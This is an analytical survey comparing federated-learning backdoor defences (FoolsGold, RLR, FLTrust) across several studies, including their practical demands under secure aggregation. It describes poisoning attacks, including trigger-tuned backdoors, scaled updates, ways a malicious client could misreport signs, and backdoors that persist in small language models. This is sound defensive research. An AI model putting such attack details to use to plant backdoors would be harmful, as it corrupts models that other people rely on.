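Researchers who design a defence also choose the attacks, data and settings for its tests. Four studies by other researchers, from 2025 and 2026, tested FoolsGold, RLR or FLTrust. FoolsGold did badly in both studies that included it, while the results for RLR and FLTrust ranged from almost complete protection to none.

Dao and colleagues built their benchmark to compare existing methods and proposed no defence of their own. They tested FoolsGold and RLR but not FLTrust, because they assumed the server has no clean data. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FedBAP*, compared their own defence with RLR and FLTrust, so they had little incentive to tune either. *Federated Art Chase*, a tutorial report for a summer school in October 2026, covers only FLTrust.

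| | Dao and colleagues | Yan and colleagues | *Federated Art Chase* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10, FEMNIST | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST | Sketches in ten classes |
| Model | ResNet-18, LeNet | ResNet-18, VGG-19 | MobileNetV4, output layer only |
| Clients per round | 10 of 100, or 30 of 3,550 | 10 of 100 | All 10 |
| Malicious clients | 10% | 10%, or 30% on Fashion-MNIST | 10% to 100% |
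| Poisoned share of their data | 31% of each batch | 50% | 20% |
| Model at the start | Trained until it converged | Untrained | Pre-trained and fine-tuned |

Ashraf, Peerzada and colleagues (2025), in *ATR-Bench*, ran all three defences, though not on every dataset. They used CIFAR-10, MNIST and USPS (handwritten digits from American mail), and divided the data using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5 or 0.3. They don't propose a defence either.

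### Results against a simple trigger

All four studies included an attack in which malicious clients add a fixed pattern to some of their images and relabel them. The table gives the attack success rate, followed by main-task accuracy where the study reports it for the same test, both in percent. Only numbers in the same row can fairly be compared, because they come from the same data and attack.

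| Test | FedAvg | FoolsGold | RLR | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 58.2 | 86.5 | 11.3 | – |
| Dao and colleagues, FEMNIST | 65.2 | 98.3 | 0.2 | – |
| Yan and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 97.9 / 85.8 | – | 70.3 / 79.6 | 88.6 / 77.9 |
| Yan and colleagues, CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 60.2 / 78.3 | – | 38.3 / 62.6 | 8.7 / 63.2 |
| Yan and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 98.5 / 59.4 | – | 93.0 / 46.5 | 64.4 / 48.0 |
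| Yan and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | 99.9 / 92.5 | – | 86.7 / 90.9 | 13.4 / 89.7 |
| Ashraf and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | – | 62.5 / 60.7 | 23.8 / 51.7 | – |
| Ashraf and colleagues, MNIST | – | 91.6 / 82.2 | 10.5 / 94.8 | 8.7 / 95.3 |
| Ashraf and colleagues, USPS | – | 90.2 / 89.7 | 10.8 / 89.2 | 17.7 / 71.7 |
| *Federated Art Chase*, 30% malicious | 21.9 / 97.3 | – | – | 1.8 / 97.5 |

The CIFAR rows from Yan and colleagues are for non-IID data, and the rows from Ashraf and colleagues are for the less uneven of their two splits.

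RLR had a lower attack success rate than FoolsGold in all five tests that included both. FLTrust had a lower rate than RLR in four of the six tests they share, while RLR had the lower rate on USPS and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

The rates of about 10% on MNIST may mean complete protection. A model without a backdoor assigns roughly a tenth of all digit images to each class, so it would score about 10% if the test images included the attacker's target class. *Federated Art Chase* avoids this problem by leaving out the target class, and its rate without an attack was 0.4%.

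### RLR's low success rates and lost accuracy

On CIFAR-10, RLR reduced the attack success rate to 11.3% in one study, to 23.8% in another and only to 70.3% in a third. RLR lost more accuracy in the studies where it reduced attack success further. When Dao and colleagues trained a model from scratch without an attack, its accuracy was 27.9% with RLR and 74.8% with FedAvg. Ashraf and colleagues found that RLR's accuracy under attack was about 15 percentage points lower than FedAvg's accuracy without an attack. Yan and colleagues found that RLR's accuracy was six points lower than FedAvg's under the same attack.

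Different learning thresholds would produce this pattern, since a higher threshold stops more backdoors but also reverses more honest steps. This explanation is hard to check because Yan and colleagues don't give their threshold, and Dao and colleagues say only that they tried to follow each method's original settings.

The low rate reported by Dao and colleagues also hides large swings, because it is an average over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Under RLR, the success rate peaked at 100% for all five attacks they tried on CIFAR-10, including the divided trigger, which never got above 46.1% under FedAvg.

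The results for backdoors on rare inputs are even stranger. RLR kept the success rate at 2.8% near the end of the attack, yet the rate was above 50% for 133 rounds after the attackers left. Under FedAvg, this "lifespan" was zero. A backdoor that barely works should not become much stronger after the attackers stop training it.

An unstable model is a more likely explanation. If the model sometimes gave almost every image the same label, the measured success rate would be close to 100% when that label was the attacker's and close to 0% otherwise. The low accuracy in training from scratch is consistent with this. Dao and colleagues don't report accuracy during the attacks, so the 11.3% is weak evidence that RLR protected a usable model.

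On FEMNIST, RLR kept the success rate at or below 0.3% for four of the five attacks, including the rare-input attack, which reached 91.6% under FedAvg. RLR also did well on this dataset in its designers' tests. But a model that always gave a wrong label other than the attacker's target would score just as well, so these tests, too, need an accuracy figure.

RLR also did better than expected against a scaled attack in a single round. Although RLR does not limit the length of updates, the attack's success rate was 0.0% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on the handwriting data. The attack came after the model had converged, when honest clients disagree on many signs, so the server would have applied much of the scaled update in reverse. This would remove the backdoor but could also damage the model.

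### FoolsGold with few attackers

In both tests by Dao and colleagues, the simple attack was more successful under FoolsGold than under plain averaging. Its success rate rose from 58.2% to 86.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.2% to 98.3% on FEMNIST.

The number of malicious clients in each round probably partly explains this on CIFAR-10. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random each round, so about 74% of rounds had at most one malicious client. If the software compared only the clients in the current round, a lone attacker could have kept full weight while similar honest clients lost some of theirs.

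On FEMNIST the server selected 30 clients per round, so most rounds had several malicious ones. The clients' histories may have been too short for FoolsGold to work well. With 3,550 clients, the average client took part only two or three times during the 300 rounds of the attack, too few for random differences to cancel. The malicious clients also had different data from one another, unlike the sybils for which Fung and colleagues designed the rule.

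Neither explanation fits the scaled attack, which succeeded 100% of the time against FoolsGold on both datasets. Dao and colleagues attribute Krum's failure in this test to the scaled updates being close to each other. That implies that several malicious clients sent similar updates in the same round, which FoolsGold should detect.

A model trained from scratch with FoolsGold reached only 10.2% accuracy without any attack, which raises further doubts about the test. The published table does not name the dataset, but it is probably CIFAR-10, because FedAvg's 74.8% is close to the 74.0% that Dao and colleagues report for their CIFAR-10 model. If so, the FoolsGold model was about as accurate as random guessing among ten classes.

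By contrast, Ashraf and colleagues measured 60.7% for FoolsGold on CIFAR-10 under attack and 67.0% for FedAvg without an attack. Both teams used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The gap of 50 percentage points between the two teams' FoolsGold results is too large for the rule alone to explain, which suggests a difference in implementation or settings.

Still, the two benchmarks agree that FoolsGold offers little protection against a simple trigger. With Ashraf and colleagues' more uneven split, the attack succeeded against FoolsGold 98.1% of the time on MNIST and 86.1% on USPS. *When Does Trust Help?*, the study of network-intrusion detection, likewise reports that neither FoolsGold nor FLTrust stops strong targeted backdoors. These results don't contradict FoolsGold's success against large groups of sybils with shared data, because that is a different attack.

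### FLTrust with an unsuitable root dataset

Ashraf and colleagues also tested the defences against four untargeted attacks, and FLTrust often did no better than guessing. Its accuracy was exactly 11.35% in 11 of 16 settings on MNIST and exactly 13.15% in 10 of 16 on USPS.

These are the shares of the digit 1 in the two test sets, 1,135 of 10,000 images in MNIST and 264 of 2,007 in USPS. The models had evidently learned to label every image as a 1.

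The root dataset is the most obvious possible cause. Ashraf and colleagues used SVHN, which contains colour photographs of house numbers, while the clients had scans of handwritten digits. The server's update therefore pointed towards a model for recognising house numbers, and FLTrust weighted clients by how closely their updates agreed with it. The most common digit in SVHN is also 1, which may have biased the model towards predicting 1.

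The attacks don't seem to be the main cause of FLTrust's collapse. When malicious clients swapped labels, its accuracy on MNIST was 11.35% at the lower attack level but 70.09% at the higher one. If the attack had caused the collapse, a stronger attack should not have raised accuracy. Other defences mostly coped with these attacks on MNIST. Sageflow, which also used SVHN as its trusted data, reached about 99% at both levels of the label-swapping attack. It weights clients by how well their models perform on the trusted data, so it does not depend on the direction of an update computed from images of house numbers.

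However, an unsuitable root dataset cannot be the whole explanation. In the backdoor tests, FLTrust's accuracy on MNIST was between 92.6% and 97.8%, presumably with the same root data. Clients in those tests trained in the ordinary way, but in the untargeted tests they used FedProx, which penalises a client's model for moving far from the global model. Multi-Krum, which uses no trusted data, also ended at exactly 11.35% accuracy in several tests. A run with handwritten digits as the root dataset would help settle the question.

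The results still extend those of Cao and colleagues, who varied the size and class mix of the root dataset but always used images of the kind the model was trained on. With house numbers as root data, FLTrust stopped most backdoors on USPS, but its accuracy under the simple attack was 71.7% with one split and 63.2% with the other, compared with 87% or more for RLR. An operator who cannot obtain suitable root data may therefore lose much of the model's accuracy even when the backdoor fails.

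Ashraf and colleagues report no results for FLTrust on CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, for which house numbers would be an even poorer match.

### FLTrust on a model that already works

FLTrust's best results come from *Federated Art Chase*, where conditions suited it. The model already recognised 97.7% of sketches before federated training began. The organisation that trained it could plausibly have kept some of its clean data, so the paper used 1,000 of those sketches, 100 from each class, as the root dataset, ten times as many examples as Cao and colleagues normally used.

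When three of the ten clients were malicious, FLTrust lowered the attack success rate from 21.87% to 1.76%. It excluded no clients, but it reduced the malicious clients' share of the weight from 34.3% under FedAvg to 18.2%.

With half of the clients malicious, the success rate rose by about one percentage point over the last ten rounds, so FLTrust may only have delayed the backdoor.

The attack was also fairly weak. Clients could change only the output layer, with 12,810 parameters, so the attacker had to use features that the rest of the network already computed. Even with every client malicious, the backdoor worked on only 54.7% of images under FedAvg after 50 rounds. When clients can change the whole network, they can train it to recognise the trigger.

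The finding that FLTrust did not measurably reduce accuracy needs similar caution. Almost 80% of the images used to measure accuracy had been in the model's original training data, while the clients' sketches were difficult for the model. The test therefore measured whether the model kept its existing ability, not whether it learned anything from the clients. FLTrust could have discarded much of the useful information in the clients' updates without lowering the measured accuracy.

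Yan and colleagues started with an untrained model, and FLTrust reduced accuracy much more. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was eight percentage points lower than with FedAvg under the same attack for ResNet-18, and 15 points lower for VGG-19. A small root dataset probably reduces accuracy more when training starts from scratch, although Yan and colleagues don't describe the root dataset they used.

### Triggers tuned to the model

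The strongest attacks in these studies adapt the trigger to the current global model. A3FL, for example, optimises a small patch so that the backdoor survives honest training.

| Attack success rate under A3FL | FedAvg | FoolsGold | RLR | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 96.9% | 100% | 64.5% | – |
| Dao and colleagues, FEMNIST | 60.1% | 97.0% | 0.2% | – |
| Yan and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 100% | – | 97.6% | 100% |
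| Yan and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | 100% | – | 86.7% | 81.4% |

Yan and colleagues also tested A3FL on CIFAR-100 and with VGG-19, using both IID and non-IID data. FLTrust failed completely in every CIFAR test, and the lowest rate for RLR was the 97.6% in the table.

RLR's success on FEMNIST is the exception. Dao and colleagues suggest that reversing the malicious updates may break the link between the attacker's target class and the features the trigger exploits. The data may have helped too, since small greyscale characters give an attacker fewer ways to tune a trigger than colour photographs do.

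Some of these successes don't depend on poisoned updates. IBA, another attack in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, trains a network to generate its triggers. These worked on the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any malicious client had started to poison it. At the end of the attack, the average success rate was 60.8% under RLR, about the same as this starting level, and 100% under both FoolsGold and FedAvg. RLR may therefore have kept out most of the additional backdoor, but the results on CIFAR-10 are too unstable to be sure.

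### Why the results disagree

How the data are divided among clients matters most for defences that look for a close group of honest clients. When Yan and colleagues used a simple trigger on CIFAR-10 with IID data, the attack succeeded 3.5% of the time against either Multi-Krum or FLAME. With non-IID data, it succeeded 56.1% of the time against Multi-Krum and 93.4% against FLAME. The attack's success rate against RLR hardly changed, going from 71.6% to 70.3%, while its rate against FLTrust rose from 64.7% to 88.6%.

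Yan and colleagues do not make clear how uneven their non-IID data were. They give a "concentration parameter" of 0.9 and say that 1.0 corresponds to IID data. In a Dirichlet distribution, these two values would produce almost equally uneven data, yet Krum's accuracy in the same tests was 76.9% with IID data and 44.0% with non-IID data. The parameter probably has another meaning, so their 0.9 should not be compared with the 0.5 in the two benchmarks.

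Uneven data sometimes make an attack less successful. Yan and colleagues also tested the LP attack, which plants the backdoor only in the layers that matter most to it. Against FLTrust, it succeeded 6% to 43% of the time with non-IID data and 87% to 94% with IID data. IID data also strengthened the attack against FedAvg, but by much less. This may be because malicious clients with typical data can make the rest of their update agree better with the server's. That would fit the earlier example, in which confining a backdoor to one layer barely lowers the client's trust score.

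The same attack can also be much stronger against one network than another. Against FLTrust on CIFAR-10, with the same malicious share, the simple trigger succeeded 88.6% of the time with ResNet-18 and 8.7% with VGG-19. The attack was also weaker against VGG-19 under FedAvg, at 60.2% compared with 97.9% for ResNet-18, but this explains only part of the difference. A success rate for FLTrust is therefore hard to interpret unless the model is also reported.

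The number of attackers in each round can also change the outcome. On Fashion-MNIST, Ozdayi and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to 0% with RLR, while Yan and colleagues found a rate of 86.7% with 30% of the clients malicious. If Yan and colleagues' server selected ten of 100 clients per round, as in their other tests, four or more would have been malicious in about 35% of rounds. Four attackers could reach a threshold of 4 by themselves, so a fixed threshold that works in an average round could fail in those rounds.

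Random client selection can also weaken an attack. Dao and colleagues found that dividing a trigger between clients is less effective than giving every client the whole trigger, contrary to what the attack's designers had reported. The designers assumed that all the attackers take part in the same rounds. When Dao and colleagues made the attackers do so, the divided trigger worked better and lasted longer. FoolsGold reduced the divided trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 37.8% to 22.6%, whereas Ye and colleagues found rates above 92% against FoolsGold with 30% of the clients malicious. Much of the difference may come from how often the fragments arrived together.

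Whether training starts from scratch also affects the comparison. A defence that slows learning can look harmless if training starts from a good model, as in *Federated Art Chase*. Once a model has converged, honest updates are also small and their signs unreliable, which is a problem for RLR. On CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues ran each defence for 300 rounds before starting the attack, to let the model adjust. A defence that damages the model could have done so during those rounds.

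Finally, errors in code and tables make small differences less reliable. Dao and colleagues report that most published attacks add the trigger after the image has been normalised, although a real attacker can alter only the original image. They also found that the official code for A3FL allowed impossible pixel values, and the attack became much weaker once they corrected this. Yan and colleagues consulted the original code when writing their own version and don't mention this error, so their rates of nearly 100% may exaggerate the threat.

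Their results contain at least one impossible number. For FLTrust on CIFAR-100, they report a maximum attack success rate of 48.01% over the last 20 rounds, but an average of 64.38% over the same rounds. The 48.01% is probably a copying error, because it is also the accuracy reported for that test. Ashraf and colleagues likewise report identical accuracy and attack success rates for FLTrust on USPS under two different attacks.

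### Comparisons that these studies leave open

Only Ashraf and colleagues tested all three defences, and they obtained results for all three only on handwritten digits. Their table of backdoor results omits FedAvg, which makes it harder to judge how strong the attacks were. Their second attack, a backdoor based on naturally occurring features, was too weak on MNIST to separate the defences. With the less uneven split, every method kept it below 1%.

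None of the four studies compares all three defences on photographs with a suitable root dataset, a learning threshold chosen for the number of clients in a round, and an attacker who adapts to each defence. Yan and colleagues come closest for RLR and FLTrust, but they leave out FoolsGold and do not report their root dataset or learning threshold.

Language models are another gap in this evidence. Dao and colleagues attacked ALBERT, a small Transformer that they used to classify tweets as positive or negative, and a next-word predictor trained on Reddit comments. With scaled updates, the attack success rate stayed above 95% on both models, including for 200 rounds after the attackers had left. However, their results tables for FoolsGold and RLR cover only images. Because these backdoors persisted, it is risky to assume that either defence would work as well on text as on handwriting.

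## What the defences require of a working system

In most of the experiments so far, the server could read every client's update, and the researchers could supply any clean data it needed. In a deployed system, the server may be unable to read individual updates and may have no clean data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reported that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule deployed applications used at the time.

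In cross-device federated learning, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or similar devices, and the server selects a small fraction of them for each round. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are at most about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round.

### Secure aggregation

Keeping data on a phone does not fully protect it, because someone who sees the phone's individual updates can sometimes reconstruct training examples from them. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates from all phones.

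Suppose clients A, B and C have the one-parameter updates 3, −1 and 2. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 70 for B and C, the clients send:

- A: 3 + 50 + 20 = 73
- B: −1 − 50 + 70 = 19
- C: 2 − 20 − 70 = −88

The server adds these and gets 4, the sum of the true updates, without learning what any client contributed. Practical protocols can still recover the sum when a phone loses its connection.

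A server that sees only the sum of the clients' updates cannot run Krum, FoolsGold or FLTrust in their plain forms. Krum needs the distances between updates, FoolsGold needs the similarities between clients' update histories, and FLTrust needs the length and direction of each update, none of which the server can calculate from the sum. Norm clipping also becomes difficult, because clients would have to clip their own updates and a malicious client would not do so.

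### RLR on two secure sums

RLR needs only the sum of the clients' updates and the sum of their signs. Each client could therefore send two masked vectors, and the server could apply the rule without seeing any individual update.

Sending masked signs would add about a fifth to each upload if a masked parameter takes 32 bits. The signs of 33 clients add up to a number between −33 and 33, so each masked sign needs only 7 bits. The server would learn slightly more than under ordinary secure aggregation, since a unanimous vote reveals every client's sign on that parameter.

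The main problem with running RLR under secure aggregation is that clients would report their own signs, which the server normally computes from their updates. A malicious client could submit +20 as its vote, and the server would see only the total.

Cryptographic checks can prevent such oversized votes. In *PRoVeFL*, Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) compared protocols that check whether every entry of a hidden vector stays within a limit. With 200 clients and 500,000 parameters, each client needed 78.3 seconds with Prio, 38.0 with ELSA and 0.73 with PRoVeFL, their own system. All three require at least two servers that do not pool their information, so the operator has to find an independent organisation to run one of them.

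Limiting the size of votes does not stop a client from reporting a different sign from the one in its update. Suppose six honest clients vote to raise a parameter and three vote to lower it, all with update entries of size 0.1, and the threshold for the net vote is 4. A malicious client wants to lower the parameter and sends −1 in its update. If it reports the sign truthfully, the net vote is 2, so the server reverses the average of −0.07 and raises the parameter. If it reports +1, the net vote is 4, and the server lowers the parameter by 0.07.

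To prevent this, each client would have to prove that the signs it reports match its hidden update. In principle, it could do so with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *ByzSFL* (2025), a system whose clients attach such proofs to encrypted updates, encryption and decryption took up most of the running time. This suggests that the proofs need not be the slowest part, although the test of larger models involved only two clients.

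RLR also needs a check on the length of updates, because the two sums alone would not protect it from scaling attacks. In the comparison by Kasyap and colleagues, RoFL, which can enforce such a limit with a single server, took 4,742 seconds on a model with 818,000 parameters, while ELSA took 18 seconds with two servers. A private RLR with this check therefore looks feasible.

### Private versions of Krum and FLTrust

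PRoVeFL can also run Krum and FLTrust on encrypted updates. The servers calculate distances or products under encryption, then decrypt only these intermediate results, disguised by a random factor. The table gives the traffic for a model with 100,000 parameters and two servers.

| Clients | Krum | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 GB | 0.03 GB |
| 50 | 3.22 GB | 0.13 GB |
| 100 | 13.03 GB | 0.26 GB |
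| 200 | 26.18 GB | 0.53 GB |

For comparison, 200 unencrypted updates of this size take about 0.08 GB. FLTrust needs much less traffic than Krum because it compares each client only with the server, while Krum compares every pair of clients. The Krum figure for 200 clients may be too low, because doubling the number of clients roughly quadruples the number of pairs, which would bring the traffic to about 52 GB. A private version of FoolsGold would also have to compare every pair.

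PRoVeFL's version of FLTrust appears to leak information about clients' updates to the servers. The servers decrypt the product of each entry in a client's update and the matching entry in the server's update, multiplied by a random factor. They know the server's update, so they can divide it out. If the random factor is the same for every entry, as the description implies, this reveals the exact direction of the client's update, including the sign of every entry.

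The published formula for the trust score also omits the division by the length of the client's update. Taken literally, it would give a client ten times the score for an update ten times as long, which would bring back the scaling attack. Kasyap and colleagues tested the encrypted rules under a backdoor attack, but they reported accuracy, which does not show whether the backdoor worked.

*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) adapts Krum and Multi-Krum to clients with different data and needs only one server, but each client's traffic grows with the model size times the square of the number of clients. With 100 clients, that is on the order of 10,000 times the model size per round. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) needs more than one server but reduces their work by compressing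 updates before the encrypted comparison. If it compressed a million parameters to 10,000 numbers, the servers would need about a hundredth as many encrypted operations.

### Random selection of clients

In a cross-device system, the number of malicious clients varies from round to round. Ozdayi and colleagues tested RLR with 3,383 clients, each holding one person's handwriting, and made a tenth of the clients malicious. They used about 33 clients per round, expected about three of them to be malicious, and set the threshold to 7.

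However, at least seven of the 33 will be malicious in about 4% of rounds, so the malicious clients could reach the threshold by themselves about 21 times in the experiment's 500 rounds. The attack still failed with at least two of the triggers, presumably because RLR removed the backdoor in the other rounds. An operator who stops training just after the malicious clients reach the threshold would not have that protection.

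Raising the threshold to 11 would cut the chance of at least one such round in 500 to about one in nine, but it would also reverse more honest steps. If all 33 clients are honest and each has a 70% chance of sending the useful sign, the share of reversed steps rises from 9% to 27%, above the 25% limit in RLR's convergence theorem. Selecting more clients is a better solution. With 330 clients and a threshold of 70, malicious clients would almost never reach the threshold alone.

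If Krum is set to f = 3, random selection would give it more than three malicious clients in 42% of rounds, but with 33 clients the server can set f as high as 15. FLTrust has no such threshold. If seven of 33 clients are malicious and all trust scores are equal, the attacker has 21% of the weight in that round instead of the usual 10%.

FoolsGold has difficulty because each client takes part so rarely. In a system like the one Ozdayi and colleagues simulated, a client is active about five times in 500 rounds. In the earlier example, the random part of each sybil's update is three times as long as the common part. The similarity between two sybils' histories is then 0.92 after 100 updates but only 0.36 after five, which is low enough for the sybils to get full weight if any other client has a similarity of 0. Collecting 100 updates from each client would take more than 10,000 rounds.

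In a larger system, the server may have almost no history for each client. If it selects 1,000 of a million phones per round, a phone takes part on average once every 1,000 rounds. FoolsGold's reliance on client histories therefore suits cross-silo systems much better, since every organisation adds to its history in every round.

### Memory and computing time

FoolsGold is the only one of the three main defences that has to store data for every client. For a model with 1.2 million parameters, at four bytes per number, full histories take about 16 GB for 3,383 clients and would take about 4.8 million GB for a billion phones. For a deep network, the server can save most of this space by storing only the history of the output layer, which is the part that FoolsGold compares. If that layer has 10,000 parameters, the histories of the 3,383 clients take only 0.14 GB.

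The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. Fifty clients form 1,225 pairs, and 3,383 clients form about 5.7 million. Fung and colleagues measured less than 1.5 seconds for FoolsGold with 50 clients. At the same speed per pair, 3,383 clients would take almost two hours per round, although an optimised program should be much faster than their Python prototype. Werthenbach and Pouwelse timed the comparisons on LeNet-5, a small image network, and confirmed the quadratic growth. Their test also used up all the memory they had allocated.

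Krum's computation also grows quadratically, but Krum compares only the clients in the current round. With 33 clients, that is 528 pairs, so the computation matters only when rounds are large or the updates are encrypted. RLR only adds up signs, and Cao and colleagues consider FLTrust's extra work negligible for a powerful server. In the plain versions of RLR and FLTrust, clients do no extra work.

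### Collecting a root dataset

FLTrust's larger burden is the human work of collecting the root dataset. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google asking its employees to type on Gboard, its Android keyboard. Labelling 100 digits takes very little time. Labelling 100 images of tissue requires a pathologist but is probably still affordable.

Making the root dataset representative is harder. In most of their tests, Cao and colleagues drew it from the clients' own data, which a real server cannot do. Google's employees probably write differently from many of the keyboard's users, so a root dataset made from the employees' typing would favour people who write like them.

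Small groups can also be missing by chance. If 1% of users write in a particular dialect, a random sample of 100 messages, each from a different user, has a 37% chance of including none in that dialect. With 500 messages, the chance is below 1%. Using more than 100 examples may therefore be worthwhile even if it hardly changes average accuracy.

An operator could ask clients how many examples of each class they have, use secure aggregation to learn only the totals, and give the root dataset the same proportions. But malicious clients could misreport their counts, and class totals don't capture differences within a class, such as styles of handwriting. The operator would also have to update the root dataset as people start to use new words, and check the new examples for poisoning.

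When a group of hospitals uses FLTrust, someone has to decide which hospital's patients the root data should come from. The hospital that provides the data gains influence because its updates tend to agree with the server's. If that hospital is malicious, FLTrust has no sound basis for deciding which updates to trust.

### How many clients an attacker can control

Many of the experiments assume that 10% to 30% of clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this unrealistic for cross-device systems. Gboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of them would be about 250 million phones. They estimate that a phone an attacker could modify costs about $25, so buying that many would cost more than $6 billion.

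By one estimate, attackers who can only tamper with the data on devices might control up to 0.1% of clients, and attackers who break into the devices and send any updates they like might control up to 0.01%. These limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from measurements of real attacks.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that norm clipping is enough in practice, but their experiments covered only untargeted attacks, not backdoors. Their estimates of what attackers can control are therefore more relevant here than their conclusion about defences.

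At these shares, a malicious client would usually be the only one in its round. With 0.1% of clients malicious and 33 selected per round, one takes part in about 3% of rounds, and the chance that two are ever selected together in 500 rounds is less than one in four. This favours RLR, since a threshold of 3 would be enough against a lone attacker and would reverse only about 2% of steps in the example above. It is bad for FoolsGold, which would have to look for the attacker's partners in the histories of clients absent from the round.

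Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator can keep out fake accounts, the threat FoolsGold addresses. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) challenges the cost argument by pricing a fake client at $1 and a compromised one at $100. In a system with 3,400 honest clients, an attacker could spend $1,458 to add 1,458 fake ones, which would make up 30% of the total. An untargeted attack of this size lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points despite norm clipping. The attack would be far more expensive at Gboard's scale, because even a 5% share would require about 53 million fake clients.

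Researchers still disagree about what share of malicious clients to test. *BadSampler* (2024) adopts the limits proposed by Shejwalkar and colleagues, while *XFED* (2026) simulates 10,000 clients, of which up to 30% are malicious.

Large shares of malicious participants are easier to imagine in cross-silo systems, because one dishonest hospital out of ten already makes up 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such attacks unlikely because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. These safeguards make an attack less likely, but a contract does not stop an intruder who has already broken into a participant's computers.

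### Honest clients with unusual data

A defence affects honest clients in every round, whether or not there is an attack. An RLR threshold high enough to stop a small group of attackers also stops a group of honest users of the same size. Suppose 5% of Gboard's users write in a minority language, and some parameters respond only to words from that language. With 33 clients per round and a threshold of 7, these users can reach the threshold in only about one round in 1,000. In roughly four out of five rounds, at least one of them takes part but too few agree, so RLR pushes the parameters in the wrong direction.

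FoolsGold and FLTrust let the operator see which clients are losing influence, because the server calculates a weight for each client. If a hospital has had no weight for many rounds, the operator can ask what is unusual about its patients. The operator can't see this with RLR, which sets the sign of the learning rate separately for each parameter. The operator could ask clients to measure the model's accuracy on their own data, but malicious clients could report false results.

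Clients can also adapt the finished model to their own data, which is called personalisation. This may help a hospital whose updates the server ignored, but other hospitals still gain nothing from its patients' data. Shejwalkar and colleagues also point out that personalisation cannot repair a badly corrupted global model, so it is not a reliable remedy for an attack.
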